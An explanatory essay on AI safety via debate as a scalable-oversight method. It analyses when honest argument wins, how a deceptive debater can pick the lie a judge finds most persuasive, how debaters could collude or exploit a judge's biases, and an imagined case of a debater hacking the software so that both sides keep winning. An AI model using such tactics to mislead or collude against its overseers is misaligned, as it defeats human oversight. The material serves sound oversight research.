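# Whether truthful argument can win a debate when the deceiver can choose among many false claims

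## How the debate game works and what it assumes about lying

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers their trainers cannot check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the system the judge prefers earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now class it as scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding systems that know or can do more than the people who supervise them.

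The problem comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This works while people can tell a good response from a bad one. People can judge some tasks they can't do themselves. Nobody can easily steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether the backflip succeeded. Other tasks are too hard for people to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the case of a judge who reads a model's code and cannot tell whether it will run. Asking the system to justify itself may not help, since, as Buhl and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, people may be unable to tell whether the justification is valid. Rewarding answers for looking good can also encourage bad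 work. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate experiments in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has every reason to give lazy, wrong answers if the layperson can't tell.

Debate is meant to help a judge assess claims that are too hard to assess directly. Suppose AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than people do, recommends a move that a novice cannot assess. A second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first copy can reply, and at the end of the game the novice only has to look at the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury that knows less than they do.

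The comparison with Go makes debate look slightly more reliable than it is, because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas the winner of a debate depends on the judge's opinion. Kovařík and Carey (2019) make the same distinction in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In Go or algebra, they argue, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but on a choice of restaurant or an immigration policy, a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

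### The rules

Irving and colleagues give the simplest version of the game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

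The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The judge has no answer key, because if the trainers had one, they would train on it directly. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other could not refute.

The debates serve as training. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and simply answer. So one debate on its own proves little. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played well and raised the criticisms that mattered.

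"Zero-sum" means that one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a recent version of the game, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the same model, in a second role as critic, attacks it. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes favour the solution, its writer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but each side should play just as it would in a zero-sum game, because every vote for one side is a vote lost by the other.

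Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Trainers have no prior, measurable definition of honesty, so debaters who share a reward could collude by making false statements that sound consistent. If each debater gains only when its opponent loses, neither has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in the other's argument.

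The proposal also relies on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Two honest debaters are in equilibrium only if neither would win more often by lying while the other stayed honest. If lying would win more often, training on the judge's verdicts will tend to make the debaters lie. In an idealised model with a limited but error-free judge, the best play gives correct answers to questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. That guarantee no longer holds if the judge can make mistakes.

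### A holiday in Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question of where someone should go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The answer is hard to assess on its own because the judge cannot see whether a better place exists. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. A judge who had to decide at this point would choose Bob.

Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport, so Alice is now ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in the lead. The exchange goes on until one debater believes no further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty is a poor signal to stop, because the judge would have ended the debate after "Bali", without knowing about the passport problem, or after Alice's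 objection, without knowing about the faster service.

The debate leaves out most of what could be said about Bali and Alaska. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) sketches another way it might have gone. Alice complains that Bali is too hot, Bob answers that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses there too. The possible exchanges form a branching tree, and an actual debate follows one path through it. If Alice can foresee which lines of attack are likely to win, and chose the passport objection, then its failure suggests that the others would have failed as well. This inference depends on Alice's foresight. If she misses a decisive objection to Bali, the judge will be confident in the wrong answer.

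In the example, debaters must also stick to their answers. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Nobody in the story tells an outright lie. The passport objection comes closest, because it is true of the ordinary service but doesn't rule out Bali. If expedited service took eight weeks and Bob said two, reaching the right verdict would depend on whether Alice knew the true time and could show it to a judge who had never looked up passport times.

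### "Harder to lie than to refute a lie"

Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Their intuition is that a true claim is already consistent with the other facts, while a liar has to make a false one appear so. They tested this in an informal game between people. Two debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel, which cannot be faked. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob claims the picture shows a dog, so he cannot concede that the green spot is an eye and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to defend that one, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle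 it.

The honest player usually won, but it is doubtful how far this result applies to AI debaters, as Irving and Askell themselves warn. A judge can ruin the game by asking each player to list as many details of the picture as possible in fifteen seconds. This works because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed, a difficulty a machine might not have.

If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues also hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. But they can imagine training moving away from it. Two debaters could learn honesty and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer practice it. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

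For the central claim to lead to honest debaters, the judge must also penalize lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) explains that, under the original proposal, judges should vote against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are also easier to refute than the truth when both sides play as well as possible, then the best debaters never lie. This condition is more exact than the central claim because it compares refuting a lie with refuting the truth. Even if Alice can refute Bob's lie, Bob will be attacking her true answer at the same time, and if his attacks look just as good to the judge, exposing the lie helps her very little.

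The 2018 paper describes the question of whether the claim holds in a particular setting as "empirical", and eight years later the evidence is still mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested 369 people on debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. They rewrote the speeches of one side, either the one accusing the culprit or the one accusing an innocent suspect, using devices such as padding, needless jargon or fallacies. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards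 the rewritten side. Honesty can have an advantage that is too small to withstand such tactics, which is roughly why Barnes and colleagues wanted a "fundamental, systematic advantage" for honesty and aimed for judges who find the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

### Who chooses the lie

Kovařík and Carey's formal model separates two choices each debater makes. In the answering phase, the debater picks an answer to defend. In the argumentation phase, it picks arguments for that answer or against its opponent.

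An honest debater has no freedom when choosing an answer, but has a lot when arguing for it. In a small machine experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters see a handwritten digit and show it to the judge one pixel at a time. Only one of the ten possible answers is true, so the honest debater must defend that one, but it can search many genuine pixels for those that best bring out the true digit. The deceptive debater uses the same pixels, but can first consider which of the nine false digits they could be made to resemble.

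The size of this imbalance depends on the question. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so the deceiver can choose only which arguments to make for it. Kovařík and Carey accordingly treat the list of permitted answers as something the designer of a debate can restrict. A request for a research plan or a computer program has a practically endless number of wrong answers. It may also have several right ones, so "the one true answer" is a simplification, but the wrong answers usually still outnumber the right ones.

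In ordinary-language debates, the two sides also have different arguments available to them. An honest debater can choose which sound arguments to raise, in what order, and which of the opponent's statements to attack. Irving and colleagues even let it win by exposing one bad argument out of several. A deceptive debater can use any sound argument that suits it and add unsound ones, though if the central claim is right, it risks refutation each time it uses an unsound one.

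Experiments also differ in who picks the answers. In an assigned debate, the experimenter tells each side what to defend, while in an open debate, a debater chooses. The 2018 proposal is for open debate, in which nobody has to lie, since both debaters may give the same answer and compete over who supports it better. Its experiments, however, fixed one player as honest and the other as a liar, on the reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater trained to play as well as possible would become honest. Most later experiments have assigned the answers too.

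Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a partial form of open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. One debater defended the answer that the model would have given if asked directly, and the other was automatically assigned the opposite side. They did not test debates in which both sides choose freely, which they left to future work. In the 2026 mathematics game, the writer chooses its own solution and the critic has no answer to defend. Under one of the two instructions the experimenters tried, the critic was supposed to confirm a solution it found correct.

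In an assigned debate, someone other than the deceiver has usually chosen the lie. For questions with several options, the 2024 study paired the correct option with another picked at random. Liu and colleagues made the honest side's task harder by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had been most inclined to think guilty. The digit experiment made it harder still by assigning the liar's role but leaving the lie open. The experimenters counted a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits beat the truth.

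Debating against a randomly drawn wrong answer shows how honest argument fares against a typical lie. But a debater trained to win and free to choose its answer can skip the many lies that Alice could refute in one reply, and defend the one that this judge is most likely to believe and Alice will find hardest to refute. This raises the question of whether the central claim still holds when the deceiver can choose its lie.

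## Why debaters defend the answer the judge finds most convincing

A debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, which depends on what the judge has seen and heard. Kovařík and Carey formalize this in a model where each debater receives a payoff between −1 and 1. The payoff depends only on the finished dialogue, including the answers, and the result of a single check the judge can make on the world, such as comparing two restaurants' menus. The debate error, which measures how far the winning answer lies from the truth, does not affect the payoffs.

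Truth can help a debater only by changing what the judge sees. A true answer may have better arguments behind it, or it may pass the judge's check. In this model the judge is part of the rules and has no goals of its own, so the judge's prejudices are part of the rules too. If the judge thinks warm places make better holidays, a debater should treat that as a rule that favours Bali.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, show that such a payoff doesn't ensure an informative debate when the judge can't check anything. Suppose Alice defends "yes", Bob defends "no", and either can say anything without penalty. Alice wants the judge to say "yes" whether or not that is correct. The speech that works best for her when she is right works equally well when she is wrong, so she loses nothing by giving it in both cases. The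 same is true for Bob. If both do this, they are in equilibrium, and the judge learns nothing from them about the answer. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is the worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that other experiments found debates that did inform the judge.

A win-or-lose verdict also encourages a debater who is behind to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to a losing Go player who starts a large fight, which worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A debater who is likely to lose anyway risks little by trying a misleading argument that the judge will probably see through. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead award a score between −1 and 1, which would penalize gambles that do badly on average.

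### Solving the arguments before the answers

Kovařík and Carey work out which answer a debater should choose by starting with the end of the game. They hold the question, the facts and the two answers fixed, and ask who wins if both sides argue as well as possible. Because each debater hears everything the other says, they can reason backwards from the last statement to the first.

In the holiday example, Alice defends Alaska and Bob defends Bali. Suppose Alice has only two objections to Bali, the late passport and the heat, and Bob has a reply to each that the judge accepts. Alice loses whichever she chooses, so this contest is worth −1 to her and 1 to Bob. If there were no expedited passport service, she would choose the passport objection and win, and the contest would be worth 1 to her.

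The value of the argument phase is a debater's expected payoff in equilibrium. A zero-sum game between two players can have many equilibria, but they all give a player the same expected payoff, so one number can describe the outcome of the whole phase. If the judge is unpredictable and a debater wins 60% of the time, the value to that debater is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Speaking last may be an advantage, so Kovařík and Carey choose the first speaker at random. If v(a, b) is the value of defending answer a against answer b, then v(b, a) = −v(a, b), and defending the same answer as the opponent is worth 0.

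Each debater now only has to pick an answer, without seeing the other's choice. Game theorists call this a symmetric zero-sum matrix game. A table of the values v(a, b) contains everything a debater needs to choose, and it doesn't include which answer is true.

### What counts as promoting truth

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the best play always ends in a correct answer. More exactly, let τ(q, a, w) be the distance between answer a and the truth about question q in world w. For many questions this is just 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A debate on q is ε-truth-promoting in w if every answer o that can win in any Nash equilibrium satisfies

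τ(q, o, w) ≤ ε.

The debate is ε-truth-promoting overall if this holds in every possible world. If ε is 0, the debate is called truth-promoting. A weaker version requires only that the average error be at most ε in each equilibrium.

The word "any" makes the definition strict. A debate with one honest equilibrium and one dishonest one does not meet it, because training could end up in either.

Later definitions of success differ in strictness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) counts a debate as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions of the kind used in training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires honesty to be a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. Dominance should make training easier, because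 an equilibrium strategy is only sure to be a best reply to an opponent who is also playing its part of the equilibrium, and an opponent halfway through training usually isn't. Li and colleagues prove their guarantee for problems that can be split into smaller claims such that a few errors don't overturn the conclusion.

### Three small games

Suppose a question has one true answer, T, and two false ones, L1 and L2. Each table below shows a debater's payoff for picking the answer at the left when the opponent picks the answer at the top.

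In the first game the truth beats both lies, and the lies are evenly matched against each other.

| | T | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **L1** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **L2** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The true answer, T, is the best choice against every answer the opponent might give, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Both debaters choose T and the judge hears only the truth, which makes the debate truth-promoting.

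In the second game L1 beats everything.

| | T | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **L1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **L2** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

T still beats L2, but a debater who picks either will lose to an opponent who picks L1, so both debaters choose L1. The judge sees two debaters agreeing, just as in the first game, and cannot tell from their agreement which game they are playing. If an experimenter assigned T to one side and a randomly chosen lie to the other, the honest side would win half its debates, even though no well-trained debater with a free choice would defend T.

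In the third game the answers beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

| | T | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **L1** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **L2** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

No single answer is safe here, so a debater has to be unpredictable. If the opponent plays the three answers with probabilities p(T), p(L1) and p(L2), a debater can expect

- p(L1) − p(L2) from choosing T,
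- p(L2) − p(T) from choosing L1,
- p(T) − p(L1) from choosing L2.

The opponent must keep each of these at or below zero. They add up to zero, so each must equal zero, and the three probabilities must be the same. Each debater therefore plays each answer a third of the time, and the judge reaches the truth in a third of debates.

Such a circle can't arise if the judge gives each answer a fixed score and picks the higher one, because nothing beats the answer with the top score, but it can if the judge compares different pairs on different grounds. Suppose a village is choosing between pumps that cost £10,000, £11,000 and £12,000. The more expensive pumps last longer, and the most expensive is the right choice. The judge ignores a price difference of £1,000 and goes by durability, but picks the cheaper pump when the difference is £2,000. The £12,000 pump then beats the £11,000 pump, which beats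 the £10,000 pump, which beats the £12,000 pump.

Doing well in most debates doesn't help the true answer much when the answers beat one another in a circle. Suppose the true answer T beats the false answer L1 in 90% of debates, L1 beats another false answer L2 in 60%, and L2 beats T in 60%. In equilibrium, debaters choose L2 two-thirds of the time and T and L1 a sixth of the time each. T's share is small because L1 beats L2 by only a small margin. If L1 beat L2 more often, debaters would choose T more often and L2 less often, so how often they defend the true answer can depend on a contest between two false ones.

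### Two debaters with the same answer

Irving and colleagues hope that real debates will resemble the first game. Because debaters choose their own answers, none is forced to lie or assigned to fool the judge. They like this partly because trainers don't know in advance what would count as fooling the judge, and partly because it avoids explicitly training a model to deceive.

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, gives a simple model in which whether the hope comes true depends on a single number. Two debaters know which of two answers is correct. They state their answers in turn, and if they disagree, each presents one piece of evidence per round for their own answer. The judge's score for each answer is the logarithm of how likely the judge thinks it is. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer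 is true, so a positive λ means that the truth is easier to support.

If λ is positive and the debate is long enough, the first debater should tell the truth. The second would lose by contradicting it, so it agrees and has an even chance of winning. If the first debater lied, the second would tell the truth and win outright. Both therefore tell the truth, even if they would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. If λ is negative, the same reasoning leads both to give the false answer, even if they would slightly prefer the human to be right.

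"Long enough" depends on what the judge believed at the start. If the judge initially thinks the false answer is nine times as likely and λ is 0.1, the true answer needs 22 rounds to catch up. The result also depends on having two debaters. With three, the answer that two of them defend gathers more evidence in each round, so a small λ no longer matters. Each debater wants to be in the majority, and their slight preference about whether the human is right decides which answer they all give, so all three lie if they would rather the human were wrong.

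If honesty is the best strategy, both debaters would most likely argue for the same answer, and it is not obvious what they would debate. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, raised this with Geoffrey Irving soon after the 2018 paper came out. He asked what such a debate would look like and what it would mean for a debater to lose by switching arguments. In Sornwanee's model, there is no debate when everyone agrees on an answer, because the human must accept it.

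Irving agreed that nobody had a satisfying picture of debates between nearly optimal debaters. He replied that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. It is still unclear what happens close to that point, and whether debaters tend toward ties, so that they want to give the same answer even when it is slightly wrong.

Both debaters can settle on a wrong answer if the judge can't tell that it's less accurate than the true one. Suppose a bridge will cost £100 million, and no argument that fits into the debate can show the judge that £104 million is less accurate. The two answers then tie. If both debaters say £104 million, neither gains by switching to the true figure, so the wrong answer is an equilibrium. By Kovařík and Carey's definition, this debate may still be ε-truth-promoting with ε set at £4 million, which might be accurate enough for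 a bridge. But ties can also involve larger errors. For a simplified kind of debate where the debaters can only reveal facts one at a time, Kovařík and Carey prove that all the answers in a certain interval are equally good choices, and the truth can lie outside that interval.

Ties are also a problem for training. When both debaters give the same answer, each earns 0, and neither learns whether the answer was any good. They may still try other answers in the hope of a win, but trainers could also push them to do so by awarding every tie to the debater who answered first. The second debater then has to find a different answer, and has to lie if the first has already given the only true one. This keeps the debates going, but it takes away the freedom to agree, which Irving and colleagues valued.

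### Why trainers can't just reward honesty

Without an independent measure of honesty, trainers who tried the simpler scheme of rewarding debaters for being honest would be rewarding them for seeming honest to the judge. A shared reward would encourage a bargain between debaters that Kovařík and Carey describe as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

A change to the payoffs can encourage debaters to keep quiet about a flaw, even if the change has nothing to do with honesty. Suppose the trainers want clear debates and decide that both debaters get nothing if the judge ends up confused. Bob has found a real flaw in Alice's argument, but it is hard to explain. If he keeps quiet, he has a 50% chance of winning. If he raises the flaw, he has a 48% chance of winning, a 22% chance of losing, and a 30% chance of leaving the judge confused.

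If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win to each side, Bob should raise the flaw, because doing so is worth 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63 wins to him. A rule that gives both sides nothing for confusion is meant to make debates clearer, but it reduces the value of raising the flaw to 0.48 wins, and Bob does better to keep quiet about a true objection.

Because the payoffs are zero-sum, the debaters have nothing to gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues argue that this holds even when the same debaters meet repeatedly, so they can't profit by trading favours across debates. But it holds only while the payoffs are zero-sum. Irving and colleagues also consider a case where they aren't, in which one debater hacks the software so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but would give up the endless wins.

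Chen and colleagues argue the opposite, that competition is part of the problem. They had six pairs of language models look for mistakes in other models' responses. For four pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, on a scale that mainly rewards finding the mistakes. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. The researchers then tried a cooperative version, asking both debaters to supply missing evidence, concede each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. Of the forms of debate they compared, only this one outperformed the better model alone on average.

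The experiment is good evidence that competitive instructions can make current models worse at finding errors, but weaker evidence against the collusion objection. In the theory behind the cooperative version, the debaters share a reward for how much their messages reveal about the correct answer, and trainers can't calculate that reward on questions whose answers they don't know. The experiment didn't need that reward because it told the models to cooperate and didn't train them on the result. If trainers instead rewarded both models for satisfying a judge, the models might learn to do so without looking for errors.

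### A judge who trusts the debaters

A real judge, unlike the fixed judge in these games, will form an opinion of the debaters over time. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this can undo an equilibrium in which the debaters are honest.

Suppose training has worked, and the debater who answers first almost always tells the truth. A judge who votes for whichever answer seems more likely to be true will learn that anyone who disagrees with the first debater is probably wrong, and will discount the second debater's objections. Even if the second debater proves that the first said something false, the judge may treat it as a slip that doesn't affect the answer. The first debater can then be caught lying and still win, which removes the penalty that was supposed to keep it honest.

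This effect can be strong. Suppose the first debater has been right in 99 of 100 debates, and the second raises an objection that is three times as likely to come up when the first is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the first debater is right fall from 99:1 to 33:1, so the judge is still about 97% confident in that debater. If the second debater never had a stronger objection, the first could lie in up to a quarter of debates without giving this judge reason to rule against it.

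Having the judge believe only what can be checked doesn't solve the problem either. Demski's example is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to decide a debate about the sum of a long list. The first debater could support its total by giving the sum of each half of the list, then of each quarter, and so on, while the second points out where a sum is wrong. But the judge will see a few verified additions and many unverified ones, which isn't enough to settle the total. The first debater gains nothing with the judge by breaking the sum down, and gives its opponent more statements to attack.

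Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied that the judge's trust should depend on whether the opponent had time to object. If a debater makes a statement with N steps left and the opponent lets it pass, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it for N steps. When no time is left, the judge relies on their own best guess. This gives debaters a reason to break their claims down, because a judge can accept an unchallenged claim without checking it. Christiano acknowledged that nobody yet knows how much a judge may conclude when a statement could survive N steps of debate.

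Demski thought the problem would be much less serious if the trainers assigned the answers in advance, because the judge then couldn't assume that the first speaker is right. But debaters with assigned answers can't both choose the true one, so the honest equilibrium disappears, and trainers can only test whether the debate exposes the side with the false answer.

The judge could also publicly commit to a rule for picking the winner before the debaters speak, and follow it regardless of who seems right. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models this approach. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite views each submit four historical cases, which the politician can check. One side has 32 cases to draw on and the other has 8, but both can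 easily find four, so seeing four valid cases from each doesn't help the politician work out which side has more.

The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. The politician could go further by ranking every possible set of four cases from either economist at random and choosing the economist who submits the highest-ranked set. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets and one with 8 can form only 70, so the wrong side, the one with 8 cases, wins about 0.2% of the time.

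The politician doesn't need to trust the economists for the rule to work, but has to stick to it even when the losing side's cases look more impressive. Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge can do this, and they leave open what happens when a judge cannot enforce every rule. They also assume that the better-supported side has more valid arguments to choose from. If the judge can't check the arguments and false ones count too, the deceiver may have more to choose from, and the same rule would then favour the lie.

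## How a wide choice of false claims helps the deceiver

The complaint that liars have more to choose from than honest people is much older than AI. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer open a paper on lying with Montaigne's remark that truth has one face while its reverse "has a hundred thousand forms". Montaigne reasoned that if falsehood had only one form, people could believe the opposite of whatever a liar told them.

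In a comment on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post on why debate might work, a reader made the same point about debate: "Maybe there are fewer truths than lies, so the liar is freer to optimise." This remark needs a few more steps to become an argument against debate.

1. A question has many more false answers, and unsound arguments for them, than true answers and sound arguments.
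2. How convincing the judge finds an answer depends partly on things other than its truth, so a few false answers may look better than the true one.
3. The deceiver can defend whichever false answer this judge will find most convincing, while the honest debater is tied to the true one.
4. The honest debater can't reliably show the judge what is wrong with the lie that the deceiver picked.

Having many lies to choose from doesn't help the deceiver by itself. A judge with no weaknesses would reject them all, and if the honest debater could expose every lie, it wouldn't matter how plausible the lies had seemed at first.

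The comment's examples mostly concern the difficulty of exposing a lie. One is the claim that nobody can explain where the universe comes from without God, which anyone can say in a few seconds. The commenter thinks that to see why it is wrong, a listener has to understand that "God" only sounds like a simple hypothesis, which requires a technical measure of simplicity based on the length of the shortest message that describes a hypothesis. In a street argument, one side instead asks who created God, the other replies that God has always existed, the first asks why the universe can't have always existed, and each reply sounds about as good as the one before. Many philosophers would deny that the original claim is a plain error, so the example is better evidence that short replies can fail to settle a question than that a lie can beat the truth.

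The other example is a thought experiment in which someone with a popular-science knowledge of quantum mechanics has to take a mathematical test in a week. Until then, the person can talk to two superintelligent AI systems, one trying to raise the score and the other trying to lower it, but doesn't know which is which. The commenter expects a poor score, because a few carefully chosen half-truths can ruin a fragile understanding. That seems likely, but the student's task is harder than a judge's, because the student has to learn a whole working theory while a judge only has to decide between two answers.

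Kovařík and Carey describe a case in which the difference in effort can be counted exactly. Suppose an answer is correct only if K separate conditions all hold, and the debaters can only reveal facts one at a time. The honest debater has to reveal all K facts, while the deceiver only has to avoid revealing any of them. If a bridge is safe only when forty bolts are sound, and each side gets thirty turns, the honest debater runs out of turns with ten bolts left to cover. In an ordinary conversation, the honest debater could ask which bolt is supposed to be faulty. A deceiver can also use up the honest debater's turns by raising an unlikely problem that an equally unlikely fact happens to fix, because the honest debater then has to reveal that fact. If the deceiver can stall for long enough, the judge may run out of patience and go with a first impression of the topic, in which case the deceiver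 only needs to choose the lie that makes the best first impression.

### Searching for what the judge rates highly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gave a more general version of the argument in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that writes English sentences, each of which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. To isolate one problem, he assumes that everything else has gone well, so the system tries only to get a high rating for its next sentence and makes no long-term plans to seize the rating button.

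Yudkowsky expects this system to learn to fool the person anyway. People can tell good arguments from bad ones only if the search that produced the arguments was not too intense. This ability evolved among human persuaders and is probably not much stronger than it needed to be. The system is useful only if its sentences earn higher ratings than a person's would, which requires searching harder than a person does.

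This is a form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an early web search engine that looked for omelette recipes by counting how often a page contained the word "omelet". This worked as long as people wrote their pages without thinking about search engines. Then spammers began to fill pages that sold Viagra with the word "omelet". Almost no such pages had existed before, so the engine's earlier record could not have revealed the weakness. A judge's good record against ordinary mistakes is limited in the same way, because it covers only the false claims that people happened to make, and a deceiver can also consider claims that nobody has made yet.

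Let V be the true value of an item, D the error in its rating, and U = V + D the rating itself. If V and D are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, an item with rating u has an expected true value of

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D)).

When the true values and the errors both have a variance of 1, an item rated 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. When the error variance is 10, an item rated 11 has an expected true value of only 1. Most of its rating is error, but its expected value is still above the average of 0.

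So in this simple case, searching harder still helps, because the value keeps rising even as the gap between rating and value widens. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on the further possibility that ratings are much less accurate for some kinds of item than for others. Suppose the error variance is 1 for 99% of items and 10 for the remaining 1%. An item rated 3 almost certainly belongs to the large group, and its expected true value is 1.47. An item rated 6 has an 87% chance of belonging to the small, error-prone group, and its expected true value is 0.86. Anyone who searched past the items rated 3 to find one rated 6 would, on average, get a worse item. With a human judge, the error-prone group might be arguments that depend on very small probabilities, or answers that fit a popular misconception.

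Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in the post that people's reasoning should make us more hopeful. Following the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, Ngo thinks that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their attempts at persuasion. It developed in a contest much like debate, and people have still managed to do science with it. But this record comes from contests between people. The commenter under Demski's post adds that relatively few clever people set out to produce nonsense, and that people can often see through the nonsense that other people are clever enough to design. AI debaters rewarded for winning might produce nonsense more often, and people might be less able to see through it.

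Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and saw it as a reason to want debate, which might "increase the maximum complexity of arguments that humans can reliably evaluate". Ngo accepted that debate, too, must fail against a strong enough search. He hoped it would fail only after researchers had used it to find methods that scale further, but had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified. Ngo's post also argues that preventing a disaster only requires reasoning good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. Many of the deceiver's lies would do little harm if people believed them, but the deceiver can still choose among the dangerous ones.

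Other readers discussed whether a tighter format could limit the search. William_S suggested a system that outputs only single steps of a mathematical proof, with a judge who rates each step without seeing the others, and did not expect such a system to learn to fool its judge. It is unclear whether arguments about ordinary subjects can be split up this way. Charlie Steiner pointed out that in Go, no stone can rearrange the board so that the opponent can't win. Steiner argued that if people have weaknesses that a speech can exploit, searching for winning arguments will include searching for those weaknesses.

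### The best of many lies

A small calculation illustrates how much a wide choice helps the deceiver, though its numbers don't come from experiments. Suppose the judge scores each answer for persuasiveness and votes for the one with the higher score. The lies' scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the average lie scores 0 and about two-thirds of lies score between −1 and 1. The true answer scores m. The deceiver looks at N independent lies and defends the most persuasive one.

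A single lie scores below m with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. All N lies score below m with probability Φ(m)^N. The best lie therefore beats the truth with probability

1 − Φ(m)^N.

Suppose the truth is far ahead of the typical lie, with m = 3. A judge would then choose a random lie over the truth only 0.13% of the time. The best of 10 lies would win 1.3% of the time, the best of 100 about 13%, and the best of 1,000 about 74%, so the same judge would usually be wrong against a deceiver who had looked through 1,000 lies. The deceiver's chance of winning reaches 50% at about N = 513 lies.

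A more persuasive truth can withstand a much wider search.

| Score of the truth (m) | Chance that one random lie wins | Number of lies at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 513 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 700 million |

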